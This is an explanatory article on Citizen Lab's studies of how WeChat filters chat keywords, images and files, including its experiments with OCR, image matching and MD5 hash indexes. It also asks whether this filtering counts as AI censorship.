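# Citizen Lab's Studies of Keyword and Image Filtering on WeChat, and Their Use as a Precedent for AI Censorship

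## WeChat, its legal duties and its keyword filter

WeChat, or Weixin in Chinese, is the Chinese company Tencent's messaging and social media app. People use it to chat by text, voice and video. They also use it to pay for things, hail rides, read blogs and post to Moments, a feed of text and pictures for their contacts. It had 806 million monthly users in late 2016, and Tencent reported 1.449 billion monthly active accounts for the third quarter of 2026.

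Some political messages sent over WeChat never arrive. Between 2016 and 2020 the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, ran experiments to learn how WeChat's owner, Tencent, blocks them automatically. Writers on artificial intelligence have since cited these studies as an early case of AI-enabled censorship. Whether that label fits depends on how much of the system used machine learning, in which a program learns a task from examples instead of following hand-written rules. The studies began with the keyword filter for chat messages, which is also the easiest part to understand.

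The main publications, by date:

- November 30, 2016: the Citizen Lab's *One App, Two Systems*, the first systematic study of keyword and website blocking on WeChat.
- April 13, 2017: Ruan, Knockel and Crete-Nishihata's *We (Can’t) Chat*, on blocked discussion of the "709 Crackdown", China's mass arrests of human rights lawyers and activists in July 2015.
- 2017: the Citizen Lab's *Managing the Message*, on the 19th Communist Party Congress.
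- August 2018: the Citizen Lab's *(Can’t) Picture This*, on the blocking of images in Moments.
- August 2019: Xiong and Knockel's *An Efficient Method to Determine which Combination of Keywords Triggered Automatic Filtering*, on the testing technique itself.
- March 3, 2020: Ruan, Knockel and Crete-Nishihata's *Censored Contagion*, on COVID-19.
- May 7, 2020: a report by the Citizen Lab on surveillance of images and files, including those that users outside China send one another.
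- July 2, 2020: Ruan, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues' *The Intermingling of State and Private Companies*, a journal article on the Party Congress data.
- August 2020: the Citizen Lab's *Censored Contagion II*, which extends the COVID-19 tests to the end of May.

### Company liability

Chinese law holds internet companies responsible for what their users post. This is usually called intermediary liability or "self-discipline". The government expects each company to pay for staff and filtering technology, and it can fine a company that fails to comply or revoke its operating licence.

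The prohibitions are vague. According to a 2016 Citizen Lab report, a 2010 policy document from China's State Council Information Office forbids "disrupting social order and stability" and "damaging state honor and interests", phrases that could cover almost anything. The authorities also don't give every company the same list of forbidden words, according to earlier research reviewed in Ruan and colleagues' article on the Party Congress. Each company has to guess what is forbidden and write its own blocklist, the list it checks users' messages and images against.

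Government pressure on platforms rises around particular events. In May 2014 three agencies began a month-long campaign against "illegal and harmful information" on messaging services, and that August new rules required users to prove their identity before registering. In February 2020 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, threatened to punish platforms for "harmful" content and "spreading fear" about the coronavirus, and named Tencent as one of three companies whose platforms it would inspect. One would expect companies to over-block, since they risk a penalty for blocking too little and mostly annoy their users by blocking too much. The tests found a lot of blocked text that is hard to explain in any other way.

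### Server-side filtering and sample testing

An app can check messages against a blocklist in one of two places. With client-side filtering, the list is inside the app on the user's device, and a researcher who takes the app apart can read it. YY, a Chinese live-streaming platform, filters this way. Its app downloads a new keyword list every time it starts, and the Citizen Lab had been decoding the updates hourly since February 2015, producing a complete record with exact dates. On December 31, 2019, one day after doctors in Wuhan warned of a SARS-like illness, YY added 45 keywords about the outbreak. On February 10, 2020, it removed five of them, mostly short, broad terms such as "epidemic" and "pneumonia patient".

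WeChat uses server-side filtering. Every message passes through Tencent's servers, which hold the rules and discard any message that matches one. Outsiders can't read the rules, so they have to use sample testing, which means sending chosen content through the app and recording what fails to arrive.

These tests provide stronger evidence that something is blocked than that it isn't. If a message repeatedly fails to arrive but a slightly altered copy gets through, the tester has good grounds to say that the text missing from the copy was on the blocklist that day. A message that arrives shows only that its particular wording was acceptable at the time. Testing can't reveal the whole list, because nobody knows which words they forgot to try. The counts below therefore include only what the testers happened to find, and comparing them between topics or months is risky unless the samples were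 comparable.

### The keyword rule

WeChat's chat filter works with keyword combinations. A combination consists of one or more fragments of text, and the server blocks a message if every fragment of some combination appears somewhere in it. The order doesn't matter and the fragments need not be next to each other. In symbols, let $B$ be the blocklist and let each combination $C$ in $B$ be a set of fragments. The server blocks a message $m$ when

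$$\exists\, C \in B \ \text{ such that every } c \in C \text{ is a substring of } m.$$

In 2016, the Citizen Lab gave an example of a combination with three fragments: 六四 ("six four", the common shorthand for June 4, 1989, when the army crushed the Tiananmen Square protests), 学生 ("student") and 民主运动 ("democracy movement"). The testers sent a group chat a harmless message in which the sender mentions having a birthday on June 4, being a student and reading a book about democracy movements. The server dropped the message because it contained all three fragments, but delivered each fragment when the testers sent it alone.

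The message has nothing to do with the 1989 protests, but that doesn't affect the result, because the rule checks only whether certain characters are present.

A combination can also have a single fragment, which triggers blocking only if its characters appear together. The testers found that 六四纪念馆 ("June 4 Memorial") triggered blocking, but a sentence saying that today is June 4 and the writer will go to the memorial did not, because other characters separated the two halves of the phrase.

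Adding fragments makes a rule narrower. A censor who blocks "Xi Jinping" alone would remove a huge amount of ordinary talk, official praise included; pairing the name with "three consecutive terms" catches mainly the talk about a third term. Ruan and colleagues tried to measure this breadth in the 531 combinations that they found around the 2017 Party Congress. They took the share of news articles in which each fragment appeared, multiplied the shares together, and multiplied the product by the number of days the combination stayed on the blocklist:

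$$\text{score}(C) = \text{days blocked} \times \prod_{c \in C} f(c).$$

The product is a rough estimate of how often all the fragments appear in one article. It is not exact because words on a single topic don't occur independently. The top 66 combinations, about 12 percent, accounted for roughly 95 percent of the total score. A small number of broad combinations therefore probably accounted for most of the blocking, while several hundred others targeted very specific text.

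### The 2016 tests

*One App, Two Systems* used 26,821 keywords that the testers had earlier extracted from other Chinese apps with client-side lists. The testers registered four accounts: two to mainland Chinese phone numbers, one to a Canadian number and one to an American number.

The server blocked almost nothing in one-to-one chat. In June 2016 it blocked two items, the simplified and traditional spellings of "Falun Gong", a spiritual movement that China bans, and in August it blocked none. In group chat, the same sample produced 174 blocked items in July, of which 95 were single phrases and 79 were combinations of several fragments. Because the one-to-one tests were run before and after the group test, a change in the list seems unlikely to explain the difference. The Citizen Lab suggested that group chats, which can hold up to 500 people, are filtered more because messages there reach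 a larger audience.

By the study's breakdown, 96 of the 174 items concerned June 4. Others were insulting nicknames for leaders, titles of banned books, foreign news outlets, and Tibetan and Uyghur subjects. Only one concerned pornography, although the sample included thousands of terms about sex, drugs, weapons and gambling that other apps had blocked. If Tencent censored those subjects on WeChat, it used another method or other keywords.

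WeChat also filtered one-to-one chat. In September 2016, President Xi Jinping misread a line at the G20 summit in Hangzhou, telling the audience to "loosen clothing" instead of "be lenient to farmers". Within days WeChat was blocking the misread phrase in both one-to-one and group chat, and it still did so in late November. The testers found the block because they looked for it after the news broke, since a sample built from other apps' older lists could not have contained the phrase.

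In 2013, senders whose messages were blocked saw a warning that cited "local laws, regulations and policies". By June 2016 WeChat no longer showed the warning, and neither the sender nor the recipient would discover that a message had been blocked unless they compared their chat logs.

The filter depended on the account, not on where its owner was. It covered China-registered accounts, those first registered to a mainland Chinese phone number, and it stayed on after a user moved abroad or switched to a foreign number. The testers observed it on Canadian networks. The filter had worked differently in May 2013, when an American-registered account had keywords blocked on a Chinese network but not on an American one. Ron Deibert, the Citizen Lab's director, pointed out in a 2016 post on the study, *WeChat*, that roughly 50 million Chinese people live and work overseas.

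The Citizen Lab could not determine why Tencent set it up this way. It considered three possible explanations: a programming oversight, a side effect of keeping China-only features such as mobile payment available to travellers, or a deliberate choice to keep these users under control.

### From keyword lists to news articles

Testing old keywords is a poor way to track censorship of new events, so in its later work Citizen Lab sent news articles and used the filter's responses to identify the sensitive parts.

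The test used a group chat with three accounts, two Canadian and one China-registered. A script copied the title and text of an article and sent them from one Canadian account. The China-registered account only received messages, and the second Canadian account was included because a group needs three members. If the article didn't reach the China-registered account, it contained at least one forbidden keyword combination. In the 2016 group tests, the China-registered accounts sent the messages, so the two designs together show blocking both to and from China-registered accounts.

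For the Party Congress study, the script next searched for the few characters that had caused an article to be blocked. It cut the article into two halves and tested the text with each half deleted. If the text got through without one half, that half contained something necessary for the block, and the script divided it again. Once only the necessary characters remained, the script inserted other characters at each position between them. If the message was still blocked, that position was a boundary between two fragments.

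The original procedure took many messages, and Tencent banned test accounts that sent too much too quickly. This limited the Party Congress tests to an average of about 230 articles a day, and each new account needed a phone number. Xiong and Knockel reworked the procedure with ideas from group testing, which finds a few positive items among many by testing them in batches. Their algorithm needs on average 10.3 percent as many messages as the old one. A machine-extracted summary of the paper in Lantern's research collection lists the averages as 35.47 messages per article for the new algorithm and 342.72 for the old one.

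The old method was also wrong in 44 percent of test cases, according to the same summary. The errors came mainly from fragments that occur more than once in an article. If "virus" appears in both halves of an article, for example, deleting either half still leaves a copy in the other. The old procedure could conclude from this that neither copy was needed and drop the word from the answer. The new method avoids this error and also handles fragments that share a character, which the server counts as two matches.

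### The COVID-19 tests

Between January 1 and February 15, 2020, Ruan and colleagues found 516 blocked combinations that directly concerned COVID-19. They found 132 in January and 384 in the first half of February, about six times as many per day. Some of that increase must reflect a wider blocklist, but the press was also writing far more about the virus by then, so each day's articles contained more text that the filter could block.

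The largest group, 192 combinations, referred to China's top leaders, mostly Xi. Another 138 concerned government bodies and policies, and only 39 percent of these were critical. One combination paired "US Centers for Disease Control" with "coronavirus", which would block much ordinary medical advice. Another came from a Foreign Ministry briefing on February 3, when the spokesperson said China had notified the United States of the epidemic 30 times since January 3. A further 23 combinations contained facts about the disease, largely taken from articles accessible in mainland China.

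The mix of topics is less reliable than the individual examples. The script downloaded more articles from Chinese state media than from other sources, and *Censored Contagion* acknowledges that this may be why so little of the blocked text was critical. The examples still show that WeChat blocked neutral and officially approved statements, whatever their share of the whole list.

The follow-up study raised the total to 2,174 by the end of May, with 162 in January, 645 in February, 501 in March, 628 in April and 238 in May. The January figure is higher than the 132 in the first report, perhaps because the second study drew on two more collections of text. As the pandemic spread, the range of blocked subjects widened from early warnings in Wuhan to quarrels between Chinese diplomats and European governments, and then to Donald Trump and the American election.

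### Who or what writes the lists

WeChat's server checks chat messages against a keyword list by plain string matching. A programmer could write this rule in a few lines, and it needs no training examples. The chat results can be explained without assuming that the server uses machine learning to apply the list.

How Tencent compiled the list, and the separate keyword list it used for text inside pictures, was unknown. A person or program clearly kept the first list up to date. In the Party Congress data, discoveries of new combinations peaked on October 14, 2017, four days before the congress opened, and by September 2018 WeChat had stopped blocking 402 of the 531 combinations (75.7 percent).

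It also seems unlikely that the state dictated the list word for word. Before the Congress opened, WeChat blocked 42 combinations that referred neutrally to party ideology and policy. They came from articles by Xinhua, the state news agency whose coverage the authorities had told other media to follow. WeChat also blocked the names of 23 of the 2,287 delegates, which looks like a mistake because it unblocked nearly all of them within two days. Ruan and colleagues think WeChat may have been acting out of caution, though they could not tell whether the company, the state or both chose to block neutral terms.

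Some of the keyword combinations look like words picked out of a single article that somebody wanted to block. "Shanghai", "background", "drug" and "virus" formed one rule in February 2020, and "Turkey", "Middle East", "Saudi Arabia" and "virus" formed another in March. Few people would consider these phrases sensitive. Software that selects distinctive words from flagged articles could produce such rules, and so could an employee working through the articles quickly. Sample testing can't distinguish between these explanations, because the server would treat the finished rule the same way in both cases.

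## How WeChat recognised forbidden images

During their usual keyword tests on January 30, 2017, the Citizen Lab's testers pasted news articles about the 709 arrests into a group chat, along with the accompanying pictures. Some of the pictures never arrived. According to Ruan and colleagues, this was the first documented case of image filtering on WeChat. The keyword filter alone could not explain the missing pictures, because it matches text.

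The testers ran a Google image search for the crackdown's Chinese name and uploaded 575 of the results to Moments, where WeChat blocked 58 of them. Most of the blocked images were infographics about the arrests, sketches of the lawyers and their relatives, or photographs of people holding signs against the torture of Xie Yang, one of the detained lawyers. WeChat still blocked some pictures after the testers had modified them, so its filter could not have relied only on matching exact copies of a file.

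That July, Liu Xiaobo died of liver cancer in a guarded hospital. He had won the Nobel Peace Prize while serving an 11-year sentence for his part in Charter 08, a manifesto calling for an end to one-party rule. For *Remembering Liu Xiaobo* (2017), the Citizen Lab collected 119 pictures posted on Twitter with his name as a hashtag. WeChat blocked 74 on Moments, 26 in group chat and 19 in one-to-one chat, where the Citizen Lab had not previously seen it block a picture.

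The two earlier chat figures were too low. The Citizen Lab's *(Can’t) Picture This 2* (2019) found that chat delivered a forbidden file the first time someone sent it and blocked only later copies, so pictures the researchers had sent only once seemed to be allowed. In November 2018 they retested 128 pictures from the 709 and Liu Xiaobo studies. WeChat still blocked 111 of them in at least one feature, including 107 in both group chat and Moments but only 36 in one-to-one chat.

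Some of WeChat's choices are hard to explain if software was judging each picture by its subject. It blocked a screenshot of the official announcement of Liu's death, issued by a Chinese city's justice bureau, but allowed a picture of the covers of two banned books, one on Charter 08 and the other a biography of Liu.

### Testing the filter on Moments

Knockel, Ruan and Crete-Nishihata (2018) tried to find out what WeChat's filtering software was responding to. *An analysis of automatic image filtering on WeChat Moments* is the short version of their study, and *(Can't) Picture This* is the longer technical report on the same experiments.

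A tester posted a picture to Moments from a foreign account, waited 60 seconds, and checked whether a China-registered account could see it. WeChat usually removed forbidden pictures within 30 seconds, so the one-minute limit kept the study to automatic filtering. The tester then altered a blocked picture and reposted it. If the altered copy got through, the change had removed something the filter relied on, as in the keyword tests. If WeChat blocked it again, the filter could still recognise the picture despite the change.

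Citizen Lab found two filters. One used OCR to read text in the picture and usually took 5 to 30 seconds. The other used visual matching to compare the whole picture with those on a blocklist. It took less than 10 seconds and often blocked the picture before the second account could see it. Both need far more computing than a keyword search. Jeffrey Knockel, quoted in the Citizen Lab's *How WeChat Filters Images for One Billion Users* (2018), called such filtering "the last thing Tencent wants to be wasting money on" and saw it as a sign of heavy government pressure.

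### Text inside pictures

OCR programs generally simplify a picture before they read it. Many discard the colour first, and the testers checked for this step by writing forbidden keywords in a bright colour on a grey background. A person can read such text easily. A program that converts the picture to grey is left with a blank rectangle, provided that it turns the text into exactly the shade of the background. Of three common conversion formulas, only one made the text disappear for all six colours tested:

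$$Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B,$$

where $R$, $G$ and $B$ are the amounts of red, green and blue. In a larger trial with this formula, WeChat blocked none of 150 pictures. Its OCR must therefore have discarded colour in this way or one very close to it.

The testers also drew characters as patterns of small squares or letters instead of solid strokes. WeChat missed 23 of 25 pictures made with squares and all 25 made with letters. These results fit a program that pieces each character together from connected patches of ink, which is another common step in OCR.

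The last step is to decide which character each shape represents, and OCR programs often do use machine learning for this. Tencent sells an OCR service to other companies and advertises that it uses deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. The evidence that WeChat used the same software is mixed. WeChat's filter and Tencent's service converted colours the same way, and both could read pale text that defeated an open-source program, but Tencent's service could often read the patterned text that WeChat's filter missed. WeChat's filter still very likely contained a trained model, since it would be unusual to hand-code rules for recognising thousands of Chinese characters. The model would have transcribed the text, and a keyword list then determined whether that text was forbidden.

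That list worked by keyword combinations, like the one for chat, but its contents were different. In April 2018 the Citizen Lab took 876 combinations that WeChat was blocking in group chat and put them into pictures. WeChat blocked 309, or 35 percent. The share varied a lot by subject:

| Subject of the combination | Tested | Blocked in pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Particular events, mostly June 4, 1989 | 17 | 14 |
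| Power struggles in the Party | 64 | 40 |
| Xi Jinping | 258 | 101 |
| Criticism of the government | 194 | 59 |
| Neutral mentions of Party policy | 84 | 18 |
| Other leaders | 113 | 21 |

Some entries are as hard to explain as those in the chat list. One combined "Denmark Queen", "big panda", "Margaret" and "visit China". The 35 percent overlap doesn't measure the size of the image list relative to the chat list. Every combination in the sample came from chat, so the test could not have found any that WeChat blocked only in images. If the OCR misread a forbidden phrase, the test would also have counted that phrase as allowed.

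### The test for an image classifier

Many of the blocked pictures contained no text. An image classifier could in principle detect them. If it were trained on enough labelled photographs of Liu Xiaobo, it could recognise him in a photograph that no censor had seen.

Tencent already sold an image classifier called YouTu, which its machine-learning research team offered as a service and which was advertised as detecting "pornographic, terrorist, political, and spammy content". The terrorism part had seven categories: militants, knives, guns, blood, fire, crowds, and extremist or religious symbols. The testers posted Tencent's sample pictures for these categories on Moments, and WeChat blocked none of them.

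This is weak evidence on its own. Tencent might have run the classifier on WeChat without blocking pictures of knives, or it might have trained a different one on political subjects. The testers needed a property that practically any classifier would share, and they chose giving the same label to an image and its mirror image. A photograph of a knife still shows a knife when flipped left to right, so a classifier should label both versions the same way. Tencent's classifier kept all seven sample pictures in their original categories when they were mirrored, and its confidence in the knife picture went from 98 to 99 percent.

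The testers then mirrored 15 pictures that WeChat was blocking. All 15 got through.

One of these images was a portrait of Liu. Mirroring it stopped WeChat from blocking it, although software that recognised Liu should have blocked both versions. Software that compares a picture with a stored original would miss the mirrored copy, because mirroring moves most of the details to the other side of the frame. Cropping the white space around the portrait also stopped the blocking, although it left Liu himself unchanged.

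The same 15 pictures served for other alterations, and the Citizen Lab's results show a filter that tolerated big changes in colour but few changes in layout:

| Alteration | Still blocked, of 15 |
|---|---|
| Mirrored left to right | 0 |
| Turned by 90 degrees | 0 |
| Height reduced by 30 percent | 0 |
| Width reduced by 30 percent | 1 |
| Colours inverted, as in a photographic negative | 11 |
| Reduced to pure black and white | 13 |
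| Reduced to black and white, then inverted | 4 |

A classifier would probably have recognised the negatives less reliably than the mirror images. The results make much more sense if Tencent kept a blocklist of specific pictures and measured how closely each upload resembled them.

Knockel and colleagues point out that a list also lets a company quickly block one picture that is spreading, or that an official has complained about, whatever its subject. Training a classifier to recognise anything that might bring a government reprimand would be difficult, because the rules are vague and keep changing.

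### What the test left open

The mirroring test shows what was blocking those 15 pictures, all of them political, but it doesn't rule out that Tencent was running a classifier elsewhere on WeChat. Many internet companies use classifiers to detect pornography, which the study did not examine. The Citizen Lab also cites a report in the state-run *Global Times* that Chinese companies were developing AI tools to review posts and pictures at the time.

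WeChat could also have used machine learning in the matching itself. The testers placed blocked pictures at different positions on a larger blank canvas, and WeChat generally still recognised them, as long as the canvas did not change the length of the picture's shorter side. One possible explanation was a convolutional neural network, which applies the same small pattern detectors at every position in a picture. Simpler methods, such as centring each picture before comparing it, would also explain the result. The Citizen Lab ruled out filtering by high-level classification, but because of this result it did not rule out machine learning altogether.

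In a follow-up experiment, the testers filled the extra canvas with copies of the same picture instead of leaving it blank. With enough copies, WeChat stopped blocking the result, even though the forbidden picture was still in the middle. WeChat compresses large uploads, which can itself affect the matching, so the testers downloaded each picture that got through, cut out the original part and posted it again to check that compression was not the cause. The filter seems to have compared whole pictures rather than searched for one picture inside another. This arguably makes a convolutional network less likely too, but the testers could not check for one directly.

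### A fingerprint of 36 numbers

A 2016 article in Intel's *The Parallel Universe*, a magazine for programmers, seemed to reveal the method. It describes how Intel engineers helped double the speed of Tencent's "illegal image filter system", which had to check billions of uploads a day on WeChat and other apps. The system smoothed and resized each picture, computed a fingerprint and compared it with the stored fingerprints of illegal pictures. People added the first fingerprints by hand.

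The article doesn't spell out the fingerprint, but it prints some of the code, from which the Citizen Lab reconstructed a likely version. The program converts the picture to grey and divides it into a 3 by 3 grid. In each of the nine cells it counts how many pixels fall into each of four brightness bands, from darkest to lightest. If $I(p)$ is the brightness of pixel $p$ on a scale from 0 to 255, the count for cell $r$ and band $b$ is

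$$h_{r,b} = \#\{\,p \in r : \lfloor I(p)/64 \rfloor = b\,\}, \qquad r = 1,\dots,9,\quad b = 0,\dots,3.$$

Nine cells with four counts each make 36 numbers. A programmer chose this recipe, and nothing in it has to be learned from examples.

The testers checked this by cutting a blocked picture into the nine cells and turning each cell upside down in its place. Flipping a cell moves its pixels but doesn't change how many are in each band. If a cell has 40 pixels in the darkest band and 30, 20 and 10 in the others, it has the same counts after the flip. The altered picture therefore had the same 36 numbers as the original. A filter that used only these numbers would have blocked both pictures, but WeChat let the altered one through.

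The colour tests also suggest that WeChat did not rely on the fingerprint. Inverting a picture swaps the dark and light counts in every cell, which usually changes the fingerprint a great deal, but WeChat still blocked 11 of the 15 inverted pictures.

The Citizen Lab suggests that Tencent may have replaced the system between 2016 and 2018. The article may instead describe a different filter, since its only example of an illegal picture is pornography. In either case, the article is evidence from Tencent's partner that the company had been checking uploads against a store of known pictures.

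A Tencent patent application from June 2008 describes another method WeChat might have used. It reduces each picture to its edges, the lines where light areas meet dark ones, and makes a fingerprint from them. Edges did matter to WeChat's filter. It recognised 13 of the 15 pictures after the testers converted them to pure black and white, while blurring, which softens edges, soon made pictures unrecognisable to it. But the patent's method records only where an edge is, not which side is darker, so inverting a black-and-white picture should not change its fingerprint. When the testers inverted the 13 pictures, WeChat recognised only four.

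Knockel and colleagues thought a perceptual hash might fit better. This is a short code that stays the same, or nearly so, when a picture changes slightly. Their candidate used the Fourier transform, which describes a picture $f$ as a sum of wave patterns, each with a strength and a position. Moving the picture by $(a, b)$ changes the positions but none of the strengths:

$$\bigl|\mathcal{F}\{f(x-a,\;y-b)\}(u,v)\bigr| = \bigl|\mathcal{F}\{f\}(u,v)\bigr|.$$

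A code computed from the strengths of a picture's spatial frequencies would explain why WeChat recognised a picture wherever it sat on a blank canvas but not when it was mirrored, because mirroring rearranges the strengths. But inverting a picture changes only the strength that records average brightness, so such a code should have caught more than four of the 13 inverted black-and-white pictures. Knockel and colleagues suggested it only as a possibility, perhaps combined with other processing, and the exact algorithm remained unknown.

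### What was on the list

The early samples came from searches for particular subjects, so they could not show what else WeChat blocked. For a broader view, the Citizen Lab tested every picture in articles that had disappeared from WeChat's public blogging platform between October 2018 and April 2019. Because of the bans on test accounts, it uploaded the pictures to Qzone, another Tencent blogging service, which used the same two kinds of image filter.

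Qzone blocked 220 pictures. After removing eight duplicates, the testers sorted the remaining 212 by subject:

- 75 concerned the Chinese government.
- 60 concerned particular events. Of these, 24 were about a scandal at the Supreme People's Court, nearly all of them copies of a letter in which a judge allegedly accused the chief justice of interfering in a mining case. Ten were about the arrest in Canada of Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of Huawei, and three about the 2018 American midterm elections.
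- 32 concerned social issues, including an advertisement for guns and some nudity.
- 25 concerned protest and dissent, such as the empty chair that represented Liu at the Nobel ceremony.
- The other 20 included references to terrorism, phishing attacks and pictures with no obvious reason for the block.

To check whether Qzone was a fair substitute for WeChat, the testers randomly selected 30 of the pictures Qzone had blocked. Qzone still blocked 29 of them. Of those 29, WeChat blocked 24 on Moments and 27 on at least one of Moments and group chat. The agreement is good, but with only 29 pictures, the true rate for Moments could plausibly be anywhere from about 65 to 92 percent. Because the sample included only pictures Qzone had blocked, the check could not reveal pictures that WeChat blocked and Qzone allowed.

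Several of the 212 pictures were not critical of anyone. One was a screenshot from the broadcaster Euronews about an Italian artist who used a tractor to draw a huge portrait of a smiling Xi Jinping in a field. Another showed the primatologist Jane Goodall with an infant chimpanzee. The Citizen Lab noted that people had recently used chimpanzees as a racial insult in Chinese controversies, but it could not clearly explain why this photograph was on the list.

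Tencent may have blocked harmless pictures because it added all the pictures from a sensitive article to the blocklist at once. In many of the deleted articles, every picture was blocked individually, including harmless ones. Five came from a *Global Times* piece attacking Chinese dissidents abroad, and five more, including a presentation slide, from an article on the trade war with the United States. Ordinary words from single articles seem to have ended up in the keyword list in a similar way. The Citizen Lab could not tell how much of the image blocklist was built this way, and its sample came entirely from deleted articles, which would make the practice look common.

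## How files sent by users, including users abroad, fed the blocking system

OCR and visual matching take several seconds per picture. On Moments this hardly matters, because WeChat can publish a picture and hide it half a minute later. In chat, people expect messages to arrive at once, so holding back every picture for analysis would make the app feel slow.

In 2019 the Citizen Lab worked out how WeChat dealt with this. The server keeps a hash index, a store of MD5 hashes of files it has already judged sensitive. An MD5 hash is a short code computed from a file's exact contents, and a server can compute one and look it up far faster than it can read the text in a picture. When someone sends a picture in chat:

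1. The server computes the picture's MD5 hash.
2. If the hash is in the index, the server drops the picture.
3. If not, the server delivers the picture and puts a copy in a queue for analysis.
4. OCR and visual matching examine the copy. If either finds it forbidden, the server adds its hash to the index.

A new forbidden file therefore gets through once. The testers confirmed this by changing a forbidden picture's metadata, which is data stored with the picture that doesn't affect how it looks. The changed file arrived, but WeChat blocked it when they sent it again seconds later. Each further change to the metadata allowed one more delivery.

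The Windows version of WeChat uploaded the original file, but the Android version sometimes closed this loophole by re-encoding a picture before sending it, unless the user chose "Full Image". After re-encoding, files with the same pixels end up with the same hash, so the sender has to change the picture itself to get it through.

Group chat and one-to-one chat had separate indexes. If someone sent a forbidden file in a group, WeChat would still deliver it once in one-to-one chat, and posting it to Moments affected neither index. Separate indexes make some sense because the blocklists differed. In the November 2018 retest, WeChat blocked far fewer pictures in one-to-one chat than in groups, though every picture it blocked in one-to-one chat was also blocked in groups. Tencent could have analyzed a picture on both lists once and used the result for both indexes, and the Citizen Lab was surprised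 that it didn't.

### Two pictures with one hash

The testers suspected that the hash was MD5, partly because a Tencent patent mentions it. They could check because MD5 has a known flaw. Given two different files $a$ and $b$, one can compute extra data $x$ and $y$ such that

$$\text{MD5}(a \,\|\, x) = \text{MD5}(b \,\|\, y),$$

where $\|$ means that the data goes on the end of the file. Software that displays a JPEG picture ignores everything after the marker for the end of the image, so both pictures look the same as before.

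The testers made two files with the same MD5 hash, one showing a forbidden picture of Liu Xiaobo and the other showing the Citizen Lab's logo. This took about five hours of computing on a rented machine. They sent the picture of Liu and then the logo, and WeChat blocked the logo, which it doesn't normally do. The two files would have had different hashes under a different hash function, so the index had to be using MD5.

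With a second pair of files that shared a hash, they sent the logo first. If WeChat also kept a list of files it had already cleared, the logo would have put that hash on the list and protected the picture of Liu. WeChat still went on to block the picture. A list of cleared files would save a lot of computing, but Tencent would have to discard the list every time it added a picture to the blocklist.

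People can't use this trick to make WeChat block a picture that is already popular. They have to alter both files together, so they would need to control the popular file before others began to share it.

### Testing changes the index

Whenever the researchers sent a forbidden picture in chat, WeChat added its hash to the index they were trying to measure. This is why WeChat seemed to block few pictures of Liu in chat on one day in July 2017 and many more the next.

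Starting in November 2018, the testers also measured how long hashes stayed in the index. They made 33 slightly different copies of each of six forbidden pictures, sent them all twice to confirm that their hashes were in the index, and then tested one copy of each picture a day for about a month. WeChat still blocked 187 of the 198 copies. Ten of the other 11 were copies of the same picture. One possible reason is that the index holds a limited number of hashes for each forbidden picture, and users were sharing that picture more often.

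A file's hash could also keep it blocked after Tencent stopped forbidding the picture. In one-to-one chat on May 30, 2019, WeChat blocked a file of "Tank Man", the photograph of a man standing in front of a column of tanks in Beijing in 1989. It never blocked copies with altered metadata. Tencent had apparently taken the photograph off the blocklist for one-to-one chat but left the old hashes in place.

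### Files sent between foreign accounts

WeChat doesn't use end-to-end encryption, which would let only the sender and recipient read a message. Tencent can therefore see every message, including those between users outside China, as the Citizen Lab's *Should We Chat?* (2023) points out. According to the Citizen Lab's *WeChat Surveillance Explained* (2020), someone asked the researchers whether foreign users were safe from political surveillance if they talked only to each other. The researchers said they thought so, then wondered how they could check. WeChat didn't block political messages between foreign accounts, so any analysis of them for political content would have no visible effect.

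The Citizen Lab's *We Chat, They Watch*, published in May 2020, describes an indirect test that used the hash index. The researchers set up two group chats, the first with three accounts registered to Canadian phone numbers and the second with two Canadian accounts and one China-registered account. A tester sent a new forbidden file in the first group, then in the second. The file's hash would already be in the index only if WeChat had analysed the file in the first group, and in that case the China-registered account would not receive it. Every test needed a file that nobody had sent before, since the second step could itself add the hash.

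The researchers first found that WeChat treated text, Word and PDF files as it had treated pictures in the 2019 study, delivering a forbidden file once and blocking later copies. When they sent more than 100 new forbidden documents to a China-registered account, WeChat blocked none of them the first time.

The researchers used a Word file containing the names "Falun Gong" and "Falun Dafa", and added 64 random letters and digits to make each new copy. They ran the experiment once each on November 27, December 2 and December 6, 2019. All three times, WeChat blocked the document as soon as they sent it to the second group.

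There were only three tests, but if the earlier sending had made no difference, the chance that these three documents would be the only ones blocked among at least 103 is at most about 1 in 177,000. A general change in WeChat's filter could explain the result only if it had switched on, off and on again, because the testers sent the comparison documents on November 25–26 and December 3–5.

### The picture experiment

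Images required a larger test because WeChat now sometimes blocked new ones immediately. The testers used a cartoon mourning Liu Xiaobo and gave each copy a new hash by adding random data after the end of the image. On the same three days, they sent 20 copies among the Canadian accounts and, a minute later, to the group with the China-registered account. They sent another 20 copies directly to that group as controls.

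| How the testers sent the pictures | Blocked at once | Delivered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First among Canadian accounts | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Straight to the group with the China-registered account | 49 | 11 | 60 |

The Citizen Lab used a chi-squared test, which compares these counts with those one would expect if the first sending had no effect. WeChat blocked 109 of the 120 pictures, so one would expect 54.5 blocked and 5.5 delivered in each row. All four counts differ from the expected value by 5.5:

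$$\chi^2 = 2\cdot\frac{5.5^2}{54.5} + 2\cdot\frac{5.5^2}{5.5} \approx 1.11 + 11 = 12.11.$$

Chance alone would produce a value this large about once in 2,000 experiments ($p \approx 0.0005$). The Citizen Lab gives $p = 0.00078$, which matches a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction, with a standard correction that reduces each difference from 5.5 to 5 and gives $\chi^2 \approx 10.01$. A two-sided test with the same correction gives about 0.0016, which leads to the same conclusion.

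A better reason for caution is that the test treats the pictures as independent, although they were all copies of one cartoon and the testers sent them in batches. The daily counts ease this concern because the difference appeared on all three days. WeChat blocked 17, 14 and 18 of the 20 controls, and all 20 of the other pictures each day.

On January 30, 2020, the researchers ran an experiment that didn't depend on statistics. They made 20 pairs of pictures, each with a forbidden picture and a harmless one that had the same MD5 hash. They sent the forbidden pictures among the Canadian accounts and, a minute later, sent only the harmless ones to the group with the China-registered account. WeChat blocked all 20. They then made 20 more pairs and sent only the harmless pictures, and all 20 arrived.

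I find no room in this result for a faster picture filter as the cause, since the second group never received a forbidden picture.

 The block can only have come from the hashes, which WeChat had computed from files passed between foreign accounts.

### New pictures blocked on first sending

The 49 controls that WeChat blocked immediately don't fit the 2019 account, in which a new file always got through the first time. The hash index can't have caught them, because nobody had sent those exact files before. WeChat must have had a quicker way to recognise at least this cartoon. Perhaps visual matching had become fast enough to finish before delivery in most cases, but that is a guess. In a note to the report, the Citizen Lab says only that it was unclear why WeChat blocked some new pictures immediately and not others.

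### Recalled messages

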